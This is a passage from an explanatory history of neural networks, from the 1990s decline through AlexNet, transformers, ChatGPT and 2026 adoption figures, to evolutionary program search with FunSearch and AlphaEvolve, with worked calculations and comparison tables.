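With affine distortions, the best support vector machine and the best convolutional network both had an error rate of about 0.6%. The network's record of 0.4% depended on elastic distortions, and the table lists no support vector machine results with those, so the record doesn't prove that the network was the better learner. The table also doesn't show how the methods compared on other kinds of data. But anyone who stopped using neural networks to read digits because they thought support vector machines were more accurate had little evidence for that.

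### How far interest declined

The best evidence of a decline comes from Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. Simard and colleagues reported that its organisers pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with titles mentioning support vector machines or certain probabilistic methods were more likely to be accepted. This is a correlation, and Simard and colleagues don't give its size. The remaining papers on neural networks may have been weaker if the strongest researchers had already moved to newer methods.

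Other accounts are recollections by researchers whose work was out of favor at the time. Hinton said that most serious researchers in machine learning had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. LeCun told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that neural networks came to be mocked and that conferences rejected most papers about them. Researchers probably remember their rejections better than their acceptances, but the pattern at NIPS supports their overall account.

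Publication counts suggest that researchers did not turn away from neural networks in the mid-1990s. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, searched the Web of Science, a large index of scientific papers, for terms associated with neural networks and with symbolic AI, which includes expert systems. They found 106,278 publications for neural networks and 65,522 for symbolic AI. In their timeline, which runs to 2005, neural networks became clearly dominant in the mid-1990s.

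The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Cardon and colleagues compared neural networks with symbolic AI, so their result doesn't show how networks fared against support vector machines. Their search also covered all the sciences, where many people used neural networks without developing them. Hinton noted that psychologists still built models with them and banks still used them against fraud. According to LeCun, at some point in the late 1990s one of the Bell Labs systems was reading 10 to 20% of all cheques in the United States. The people who turned away were mainly specialists in learning methods, who would have had to make deep networks work.

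### Who continued, and with what money

DARPA's eight-year programme ended in the mid-1990s. Funding then went through what Alspector and Dietterich described as "a bit of a downturn" before the agency started a deep learning programme in 2009.

Even LeCun stopped working on neural networks for about five years. When AT&T split up in 1996, his research group and the engineers who had turned its cheque readers into products ended up in different companies. The patents on convolutional networks went to a third company, NCR, where LeCun said nobody knew what a convolutional network was. He took over Jackel's department and worked on compressing scanned documents for the internet. His case suggests that corporate reorganisation, as well as scientific fashion, interrupted the research.

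LeCun returned to neural networks in 2002, first at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton and from 2003 at New York University. Around 2003 he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio started what he called a "conspiracy" to revive interest in systems that learn their own features. Hinton had moved back to Canada from Britain and started a programme on neural computation and perception, funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The programme helped them rebuild a small community, though LeCun said the effort had little success until 2006 or 2007. At Microsoft, Simard and colleagues wanted to make convolutional networks simple enough for ordinary engineers to use for document analysis.

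### How the objections and the bets turned out

The critics were right about vanishing gradients, but the problem came from the choice of units and starting weights. Hinton agreed that deep networks had failed partly because their starting weights were typically too small. The remedies found after 2006 were simpler than even the supporters of neural networks had expected.

Local minima turned out to be much less of an obstacle than expected. LeCun told Tom Mitchell that he, Hinton and Bengio had believed a deep network needed layer-by-layer pretraining before backpropagation could be useful. Better units and a few other changes made pretraining unnecessary. If poor local minima had been as common as people feared, gradient descent from a random start should have failed even with these changes.

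The complaint about settings was partly out of date by 2003. Simard and colleagues tried three standard refinements, momentum, penalties on large weights and separate learning rates for different layers, and found that none helped. They suspected that researchers had invented some of these tricks to cope with slow computers. Their results also support Hinton's main explanation for the failures of the 1990s, that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. An ordinary network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.6% in the earlier tests, while their slightly smaller one reached 1.1%. They attributed the improvement to a different error function and to hardware about 30 times as fast, which allowed hundreds of passes through the data.

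Hinton's explanation also makes the popularity of support vector machines look more reasonable. He distinguished noisy data with fewer than about 100 measurements and a simple structure from images and speech, which have many more measurements and a complicated structure. He still recommended trying a support vector machine on the first kind. Many researchers in the 1990s worked with such data, so the switch was sensible for them. They were wrong, however, to assume that the same method would also be best for images and speech.

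Jackel lost the first bet, which he had proposed, because nobody had the theory he wanted by 2000. Vapnik had proposed the second and lost it because people were still using large networks trained with backpropagation in 2005. LeCun said in 2014 that much of the practical work in deep learning used networks "not very different" from those of the late 1980s and early 1990s, though they were far larger.

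Jackel would probably have lost the first bet even with a much later deadline. *the paper that killed deep learning theory* discusses an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, after giving the photographs random labels. The network still learned the assigned labels for 95.2% of the photographs. Such a network can do no better than guess on new photographs, which is wrong 99.9% of the time. An error bound based only on the network's flexibility and its training error has to allow for this case, so it can't explain why the same kind of network does well when the labels are true.

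Vapnik was right that the theory was missing, but he wrongly expected people to stop using the networks because of it. In 2015 he acknowledged their impressive performance on practical problems but still thought deep learning resembled brute force, according to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015).

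## How neural networks came into general use, 2006 to 2026

Between 2006 and 2012, a few research groups got neural networks with many layers to beat other methods at recognising speech and photographs, and technology companies put the results into products almost immediately. Most users didn't know these products contained neural networks. That changed after 2017, when a new design for handling text led to chatbots that people use directly.

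### Training one layer at a time

Hinton's group published a way round vanishing gradients in 2006. Hinton, Osindero and Teh, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a deep network one layer at a time, starting at the input. The first hidden layer looks at images without any labels and learns to represent them well enough to reconstruct them. Each weight changes by

Δ*w* = *ε* (*a* − *b*)

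where *a* is how often the two units it connects are on together when the network sees real images, *b* is how often they are on together when it sees its own reconstructions, and *ε* is the learning rate. If *a* is 0.30, *b* is 0.20 and *ε* is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.01, which makes the reconstructions a little more like the real images. No error signal has to travel down from the output, so none can vanish on the way.

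Once the first layer is trained, its activity becomes the training data for the second layer, and so on up the network. A slower procedure then adjusts all the weights together. Researchers soon used backpropagation for this last step, and the earlier layers no longer had to start from random weights.

Hinton and his co-authors reported an error rate of 1.25% on the MNIST digits, without adding distorted copies of the training images, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine. The difference is 15 digits in 10,000. The result mattered mainly because it showed that a deep network could learn at all, when many researchers thought the attempt was hopeless.

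Pretraining turned out to be temporary. Yoshua Bengio, who worked on the same Canadian programme, wrote in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016) that in 2011 its researchers found a better way to train even deeper networks by changing what each unit computes. The new rectified linear unit outputs its sum *s* if *s* is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 when *s* is positive, so ten layers of active units multiply the error signal by 1¹⁰ = 1, whereas ten layers of logistic units would multiply it by at most a millionth.

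### Graphics processors

A neural network layer with 500 inputs and 500 units needs 250,000 multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor of the 2000s did a few at a time, while a GPU, designed to calculate the colours of many pixels at once for video games, could do hundreds.

In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used a GPU to run a neural network algorithm nearly 20 times as fast, according to *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022) by Dean, then head of Google's research division. The best-known measurement came from Stanford University in 2009. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng applied GPUs to the kind of network that Hinton had been pretraining. They reached speedups of up to 72.6 times and cut the training time of a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

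Other estimates of the speedup are lower. Bengio put it at about ten times, and the journalist Roger Parloff at 20 to 50 times, in *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (2016). The figure depends on the network and on how well the program for the ordinary processor is written, so 72.6 is best read as a maximum. Even a tenfold speedup let a student run in three days an experiment that had taken a month.

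### Speech recognition on phones

In the summer of 2009, Li Deng of Microsoft invited Hinton to visit, and Deng's group tried deep networks on speech. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research told Parloff that the first prototype improved accuracy by more than 30%. The network replaced only the part of the recogniser that estimated which speech sound each short slice of the recording contained, and older software still assembled the sounds into words. Companies could therefore adopt it without rebuilding their products.

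Microsoft put deep learning into its commercial speech products in 2011, according to Lee, and Google followed in August 2012. Bengio dated the first speech products to 2012, probably because he was thinking of phones. By November 2012, Apple's assistant Siri was also using deep learning, through software from Nuance, according to the New York Times article *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012).

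Richard Rashid, Microsoft's head of research, said that the new software made 30% fewer errors than earlier models, getting one word in seven or eight wrong instead of one in four or five. The 30% figure is at the low end of the improvement those rates imply, since going from one in five to one in seven is a reduction of 29%. Rashid called the system "still far from perfect", and one wrong word in seven is still a lot for dictation. But he considered it the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979, and he expected more data to improve it further.

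### AlexNet

Speech researchers were already convinced when AlexNet persuaded most people who worked on images. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students, entered it in the 2012 contest based on ImageNet. Entrants had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph showed. The students' entry missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. That is 42% fewer errors, though Parloff's article describes it as "almost twice the accuracy". The winning entry averaged the guesses of several networks, but a single one, with an error rate of about 18%, would still have won easily.

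AlexNet was a convolutional network, like the cheque readers of the 1990s. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million weights (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). The network used rectified linear units, which in a smaller test learned about six times as fast as S-shaped ones.

AlexNet had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million photographs, so overfitting was the main danger. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reduced it in two ways. They trained the network on random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from images of 256 by 256, and on mirror images of those patches, so each photograph gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 slightly different examples. They also switched off a random half of the units in two of the large layers at every training step, a technique called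 dropout, so that no unit could rely on the presence of particular others. The network was too big for the memory of one GPU, so they split it across two gaming cards, and training took five to six days.

AlexNet followed a similar success in 2011. Markoff reported that a program from a Swiss laboratory in Lugano had identified German traffic signs with 99.46% accuracy, compared with 99.22% for the best of 32 people. Recognizing traffic signs is a narrower task than classifying ImageNet's pictures, whose categories ranged from dog breeds to household objects. Hinton said AlexNet's result convinced "lots and lots of people who had been very skeptical before". Google hired him and both students, Facebook hired LeCun, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, hired Andrew Ng.

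Another network from 2012 shows how much hardware the GPUs saved. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with a billion connections, trained on 10 million images from the internet. One of its units learned to respond to cats, although nobody had labelled any. Training took three days on a Google cluster of 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Epoch AI, a research group that collects figures on AI training, estimates that this required 6.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, about as many as the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ the students needed to train AlexNet on two gaming cards.

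### The cheque reader and AlexNet compared

LeNet-5, the 1998 version of AT&T's cheque-reading network, makes it possible to measure how much had changed in 14 years. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives a formula for the arithmetic needed to train a network:

operations = *m* × 2 × 3 × *n* × *p*

Here *m* is the number of multiply-adds the network needs for one example, *n* is the number of training examples, and *p* is the number of passes through them. The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-add is counted as two operations, and the factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes together.

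For LeNet-5, this gives 345,000 × 2 × 3 × 60,000 × 20 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹². For AlexNet, it gives 750 million × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷.

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000 times |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 20 times |
| Passes through the images | 20 | 90 | 4.5 times |
| Multiplications per image | 345,000 | 750 million | 2,200 times |
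| Operations in training | 2.5 × 10¹² | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 195,000 times |

Epoch AI's estimates, 2.8 × 10¹² and 4.7 × 10¹⁷, differ by a factor of about 170,000. Such counts may be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that hardly matters when the difference is this large.

Training time barely changed between LeNet-5 and AlexNet. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on one processor of a Silicon Graphics server, which works out to about 12 million operations per second. At that speed, AlexNet would have taken more than 1,300 years. A better program might have run ten times as fast on the same machine, but training would still have taken more than a century. Nobody with an ordinary laboratory budget could have trained AlexNet in 1998, whatever they believed about neural networks.

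### Translation and transformers

Google's translation service had pieced together phrases found in translated documents. In September 2016 the company began to replace this method with a neural network that processes the whole sentence before translating any of it. Google reported 60% fewer errors on average in tests where people rated isolated, simple sentences, so the gain on ordinary documents may have been smaller. By November the network was translating between English and eight other languages, and these translations made up more than 35% of the service's queries. Google had said that spring that more than 500 million people used the service.

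OpenAI estimated that training the production system took about 7 × 10²¹ operations, some 15,000 times as many as AlexNet. The estimate is rough because it depends on a guess about how much more data Google used in production than in its published experiments. The plausible range is about 2 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²².

Google's system was a recurrent network, which reads words one at a time. It can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so much of a GPU sits idle during training. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed the transformer in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. The transformer processes all the words of a training text at once and uses a calculation called attention to work out which words are relevant to which.

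For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word with query *q*, it compares *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of every word in the text and gives word *j* the share

*a*ⱼ = e^(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σ e^(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the words. The shares add up to 1. The network then adds up the values of all the words, each multiplied by its share.

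In the sentence "The jug fell off the shelf and it broke," the exponents for "it" might be 2 for "jug" and 0 for "shelf". If we ignore the other words, since e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁰ = 1, "jug" gets a share of 7.4 / 8.4 ≈ 0.88 and "shelf" gets 0.12. The updated version of "it" then mostly contains information about the jug. Backpropagation, rather than a programmer, finds the weights that produce the queries, keys and values.

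Attention also connects distant words directly, so an error signal doesn't have to pass through every word between them. But the computation required grows with the square of the length of the text, since a text of 1,000 words has a million pairs to compare.

The transformer was important because it let companies use far more computing productively, though it did not itself require enormous computers. OpenAI estimated that the training for the original paper took about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, only 16 times as many as AlexNet and roughly a thousandth as many as Google's production system.

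### ChatGPT

Labelling photographs takes people a great deal of time. Language models don't need labelled text, because they train by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, which is already in the text. Any sentence on the internet could therefore serve as a set of training examples. OpenAI used this method with the transformer to train its GPT models, and made each much larger than the last. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates.

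| Network | Year | Operations in training | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 |

Training xAI's Grok 4 took about a billion times as many operations as training AlexNet had almost 13 years earlier, equivalent to doubling roughly every five months.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It was a descendant of GPT-3, trained further by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to favour the kind they preferred. The underlying model was not much more capable than those software developers could already rent from OpenAI. But anyone could use ChatGPT for free by typing ordinary sentences into a web page, and a single network could now draft a letter, translate it and correct a program. Earlier networks had each done one job,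 so every new use had needed new training data and specialists to prepare it. This was one of the main reasons the use of neural networks stayed narrow in the 1990s.

OpenAI said that 100 million people were using ChatGPT each week by November 2023. HNC's Falcon had already affected more than 100 million cardholders in 1999, but few of them had heard of it.

### Why it took so long

Most of the people involved attribute the delay to a lack of computing power. Dean wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with 64 processors instead of one, and thought this might be enough to make them useful on more interesting problems. He later concluded that they had needed about a million times as much computing power. He credits Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, with providing it from about 2008.

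Moore's law alone can't account for a millionfold increase. At one doubling every two years, 18 years give a factor of about 500. Parloff wrote that computing power rose by three to four orders of magnitude and that GPUs were 20 to 50 times more efficient, which together make a factor of 20,000 to 500,000. A larger budget could account for the rest.

The long-term record also suggests that the pace of progress depended more on hardware than on fashion. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates for 123 notable systems, most of them neural networks. It found that the computing used in training doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The growth rate changed, but the amount of computing did not suddenly jump. OpenAI had found a similar pattern with fewer systems, and noted that periods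 of enthusiasm and disappointment in AI had little visible effect on the amount of computing used. Both collections consist of systems that became well known, so they can't show what researchers might have tried if more of them had believed in large networks.

Data were the other obvious shortage. A network with 60 million weights would have been useless for recognising photographs without enough labelled examples to train on. Fei-Fei Li, then a new professor, began assembling ImageNet in 2007 and put it online in 2009. It eventually held more than 14 million labelled images. The photographs came from the web, which hardly existed when DARPA's advisers wrote their report, and she also needed the web to find enough people to label them. The value of more data was already known, because LeNet-5's developers had seen its error rate fall as they increased the number of training digits from 15,000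 to 60,000, but collecting a million labelled photographs was a large and unglamorous job.

The effect of better algorithms is harder to isolate, because researchers usually changed several things at once. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) isolated it by measuring how much arithmetic later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have cut the cost of the same arithmetic by a factor of only 11. The figure of 44 is somewhat high, since AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the improvement would have been 30 times.

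But the quantity of computing grew much faster than either. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective computing available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Using more operations contributed a factor of about 300,000, and using them more efficiently contributed a factor of only about 25. Most of the increase in operations came from companies paying to run many more chips in parallel. Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth over a longer period, so the split is approximate. It also understates what algorithms contributed, because it measures only the reduction in computing needed to match an old result, and not new abilities such as translation, which AlexNet could not have gained from any amount of computing.

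#### Could it have worked earlier?

Some evidence suggests that the breakthrough could have come sooner. In 2007 Google trained two language models, one on 400 machines and the other on 1,500. Epoch AI estimates that they took 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, both more than AlexNet. A rich company could therefore have paid for AlexNet's computation five years before two students ran it on gaming cards. However, Google's models were not neural networks. They mainly counted how often sequences of words occurred, a job that many machines can share with little communication. Machines that train one neural network together have to exchange corrections constantly, and Google didn't build software for this until around 2011.

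If the design of 2019 had existed earlier, matching AlexNet would have taken about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ / 44 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, that is less than twice the 6.3 × 10¹⁵ that Bengio's group at the University of Montreal had used for a neural language model in 2000. So in principle, the hardware for recognising photographs was within reach of a university twelve years before AlexNet.

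In practice this matters less than it seems to, because nobody in 2000 knew the design. Researchers found it through thousands of experiments on fast GPUs, partly by having computers search through possible designs. The labelled photographs didn't exist either. Researchers could have used the rectified linear unit earlier, since it needs no special hardware and is simpler than the logistic unit. With it, and with more people working on the problem, deep networks might have beaten other methods on smaller tasks several years before 2012. For photograph collections on the scale of ImageNet, 2009 is probably the earliest realistic date, because the data, affordable GPUs and programs for using them came together that year.

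#### Was it luck?

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Video game players who wanted more realistic graphics paid for the development of GPUs, which were not designed for machine learning. Unlike the specialized neural chips of the 1990s, GPUs had a mass market before any researcher used them.

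Luck had more to do with when neural networks came into wide use than with why they benefited more than their rivals. A GPU is good at any calculation that splits into many similar parts. Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer published a way to train support vector machines on GPUs in 2008, a year before Raina and colleagues published theirs for deep networks, and a genetic algorithm can test many candidates in parallel too. All three methods got faster, but only neural networks kept improving as they grew, because backpropagation still gives a useful correction for every one of millions of weights. Hinton told Markoff in 2012 that the approach "scales beautifully", and that one basically had to keep making it bigger and faster. The next decade proved him right, provided that "bigger" included the data.

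After GPUs, which were made for graphics, proved useful for neural networks, Google designed its own chips specifically for such networks. It had been using them for more than a year when it revealed them in May 2016. Dean explained that neural networks still work with imprecise arithmetic, often using 8-bit numbers where scientific programs use 32 or 64 bits, so a chip has room for many more multipliers. Free software such as Theano, from 2010, and Google's TensorFlow, from 2015, also helped by working out the backward pass automatically. A programmer only has to describe the network, which removed much of the "black magic" that had put people off in the 1990s.

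### Companies, users and money

After 2012, companies adopted neural networks much faster than in the 1990s. Parloff reported that Google had two deep learning projects in 2012 and more than 1,000 by 2016. In the same article, he reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, had quarterly data-centre revenue of $151 million, more than double that of a year before. Nvidia's finance chief attributed the vast majority of the growth to deep learning. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $62.3 billion, about 400 times as much.

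In early 2026, large buyers planned to spend still more that year. Amazon planned about $200 billion in capital spending, Google's parent company Alphabet planned $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion, for a total of roughly half a trillion dollars. All three companies named AI as the main reason for the increase, though not all of the spending was for AI.

This is spending on equipment, which could exceed what customers will pay for. Sales to end users were much smaller. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's revenue had passed a rate of $20 billion a year in 2025, up from $2 billion in 2023. Even so, OpenAI alone was selling twenty times as much as Stewart had forecast for the whole market in 1995, before allowing for inflation.

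By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and more than 900 million in February 2026. These figures may include some people more than once, under different accounts, but they leave out anyone who used only a competitor's chatbot or who used a neural network without noticing, in a phone's camera or a search engine.

Firms were less likely than individuals to have officially adopted AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses put the share at about 18% around the beginning of 2026. Neither survey measures the use of neural networks specifically, but most of the uses they list, such as generating text and recognising speech or images, now depend on neural networks. Such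 surveys can also miss employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative. When they count firms rather than workers, a very small firm has as much weight as a supermarket chain, so the results are a poor measure of how much work AI does.

### When neural networks met each measure

The dates below depend on the thresholds chosen, as they did for the melon tester. For sales, the threshold is the $1 billion a year that Stewart expected by 1995. Nvidia's data-centre business passed it in 2017, although part of that revenue had nothing to do with neural networks. For direct users, one threshold is a tenth of the world's adults, or about 600 million people. There is no single date for when networks came to do most of a task, because they took over card fraud detection decades before they took over translation. Their share of all computing is a separate measure, relevant to Kurzweil's forecasts.

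| Measure | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First paid use, any network | Single-neuron equalisers work on long-distance telephone lines | Before 1988 |
| First paid use, deep learning | Microsoft adds it to commercial speech products | 2011 |
| Sales of $1 billion a year, chips | Nvidia's data-centre business passes the threshold | 2017 |
| Sales of $1 billion a year, one AI developer | OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of $2 billion a year | 2023 |
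| Share of a narrow task | 16 of the 25 largest card issuers use Falcon | 1999 |
| Share of a general task | A neural network handles over a third of Google Translate's queries | 2016 |
| 100 million people, indirectly | Falcon monitors more than 260 million cards | By 1999 |
| 100 million people, directly | ChatGPT reaches 100 million weekly users | 2023 |
| One adult in ten, directly | ChatGPT passes about 600 million weekly users | 2025 |

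## Evolutionary search since 2017

Evolutionary search has revived since 2017, almost entirely in combination with neural networks. The early experiments used it instead of backpropagation to adjust a network's weights. In the more important systems since 2023, a language model writes changes to a computer program, and an evolutionary procedure selects which versions to build on. These systems have set mathematical records and improved Google's data centres, but researchers disagree about how much the evolutionary procedure contributed to these results.

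### Evolving a network's weights

In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) at Uber tested whether a simple genetic algorithm could train a network with more than four million weights. They bred networks to play 13 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Each generation had about 1,000 networks. The program copied the highest scorers and added small random numbers to the weights of each copy. It also kept the best network unchanged. The group left out crossover for simplicity.

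The genetic algorithm was compared with DQN and A3C, which both use backpropagation, and with an evolution strategy from OpenAI. A3C had the best score on four games, and the other three methods on three each. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on a desktop computer with four GPUs, compared with about four days for A3C and seven to ten for DQN. However, it used a billion frames of play, five times as many as DQN.

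Despite its name, OpenAI's evolution strategy resembles gradient descent. It tries many small random changes to the network's weights, then moves the weights in an average of those directions, with better changes counting for more. This approximates the gradient that backpropagation would calculate. A genetic algorithm instead keeps only the best-performing candidates.

Games suit evolutionary methods unusually well because nobody can specify the right move for every frame, so gradient methods also have to learn from the score and lose much of their usual advantage. Some of the games were also weak tests of learning, since trying random networks and keeping the best one beat A3C on six games and DQN on three. The experiment showed that a genetic algorithm could optimize millions of weights, but it was not evidence for replacing backpropagation where labelled examples exist.

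Other researchers, including a group at Google, evolved the layout of networks and trained the weights with backpropagation. Each fitness test took a lot of computation because the program had to train a network before it could score the layout.

### A language model as the source of variation

A small random change to a weight usually has a small effect, but a random change to a program's text usually stops it from running. Koza's genetic programming avoided this by exchanging and altering whole pieces of a program using hand-written rules. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a particular field. A language model has learned from a lot of code, so it can propose the kind of change a programmer might try.

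AlphaEvolve is the system they built at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a separate program that scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle:

1. It draws a parent program from a store of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt together with their scores and some instructions.
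3. A language model replies with an edit, consisting of lines to remove and lines to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the new program, often with cheap tests first so that bad candidates drop out early.
5. If the new program is promising, it joins the store with its score.

For example, a program might assign jobs to two machines. Machine A has 8 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory free, and machine B has 4 processors and 8 gigabytes. The evaluator sends four jobs one at a time and counts how many are placed. The parent program chooses the machine with the most free processors, provided the job fits. It sends the first job to A, which uses up A's memory and leaves seven of its processors idle.

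The language model sees this rule and its score of 2, and proposes ranking the machines by a formula instead:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

where *c* is the fraction of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* is the fraction of its free memory. For the first job, machine A has *c* = 1/8 and *m* = 1, which gives −9.25. Machine B has *c* = 1/4 and *m* = 1/2, which gives −3.25, so the job goes to B.

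| Job | Needs | Parent's choice | New program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 processor, 4 GB | A | B |
| 2 | 4 processors, 1 GB | B | A |
| 3 | 1 processor, 4 GB | No room | B |
| 4 | 4 processors, 1 GB | No room | A |
| Score | | 2 | 4 |

The new program joins the store with a score of 4 and may become a parent in a later cycle. If the edit had contained a typing error, the program would have failed to run and been discarded.

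The machines and jobs in this example are invented, but the formula is one that AlphaEvolve produced for Google's data centres. It started from the rule then in use and presumably took more than one cycle. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* equals *m*, so a job tends to go where it would use processors and memory in equal proportion.

A store that kept only the top scorers would soon fill up with near copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to prevent this. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly on their own. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if some types score poorly overall.

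### FunSearch

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch's best-known results concern cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In two dimensions, the largest cap set contains four of the nine points, but the size of the largest among the 6,561 points in eight dimensions is unknown. FunSearch raised the eight-dimensional record from 496 to 512, according to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024).

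FunSearch also improved a bound on how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions, *n*. For large *n*, the set's size is roughly a constant raised to the power *n*, and FunSearch raised the proven minimum for that constant from 2.2180 to 2.2202. In 1,000 dimensions, this increase makes the guaranteed size about 2.7 times as large.

FunSearch could evolve only a single function of up to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of samples. Novikov and colleagues reported that using a larger language model helped AlphaEvolve but not FunSearch.

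### AlphaEvolve in mathematics and data centres

Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Novikov and colleagues had tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the improvements were very small. For example, a bound on a problem of Paul Erdős's fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Most of the discoveries were on problems suggested by two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to pose them.

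The most publicised result concerned matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices (square grids of numbers) with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications (7 × 7). AlphaEvolve's method uses 48, and it works even when the entries are complex numbers.

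AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by evolving a program that uses gradient descent to search for such methods. The program began as a standard gradient-based search, and across 15 mutations AlphaEvolve changed its initial values, error function and step rule, among other things. AlphaEvolve's language model was also trained by gradient descent.

In Google's data centres, the scheduling formula recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle because either memory or processors had run out. Google first tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after the rollout confirmed the gain. The formula is low-risk because it only ranks machines that already have room for the job. The engineers preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task, partly because they could read and debug the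 formula.

AlphaEvolve also used Gemini, Google's language model, to propose changes to one of the routines used to train Gemini itself. The changes sped up the routine by 23% on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the routine had taken up only about 5% of that time.

### Which results still stand

Researchers have since overtaken several of these results.

| Problem | Earlier record | Evolved result | Best known in autumn 2026 |
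|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a cap set, 8 dimensions | 496 | 512 (FunSearch) | 512 |
| Growth constant of cap sets, proven minimum | 2.2180 | 2.2202 (FunSearch) | 2.2292 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 (AlphaEvolve) | 604 |
| Multiplications for a 4×4 matrix times a 4×4 | 49 | 48 (AlphaEvolve) | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 4×4 matrix times a 4×5 | 62 | 61 (AlphaEvolve) | 61 |

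*X-evolve* (Zhai et al., 2025), which also combines a language model with evolution, raised the lower bound on the growth constant to 2.2203. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) raised it much further, to 2.2292, with a recursive construction. This gain over FunSearch's bound was about four times as large as FunSearch's gain over the previous one.

FunSearch's 512-point cap set has lasted better. *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (Holden, November 2026) raised the record in nine dimensions from 1,082 points to 1,104 by extending an older cap set of 236 points. The new set has three layers of 512, 80 and 512 points, and both outer layers turned out to be equivalent to FunSearch's set.

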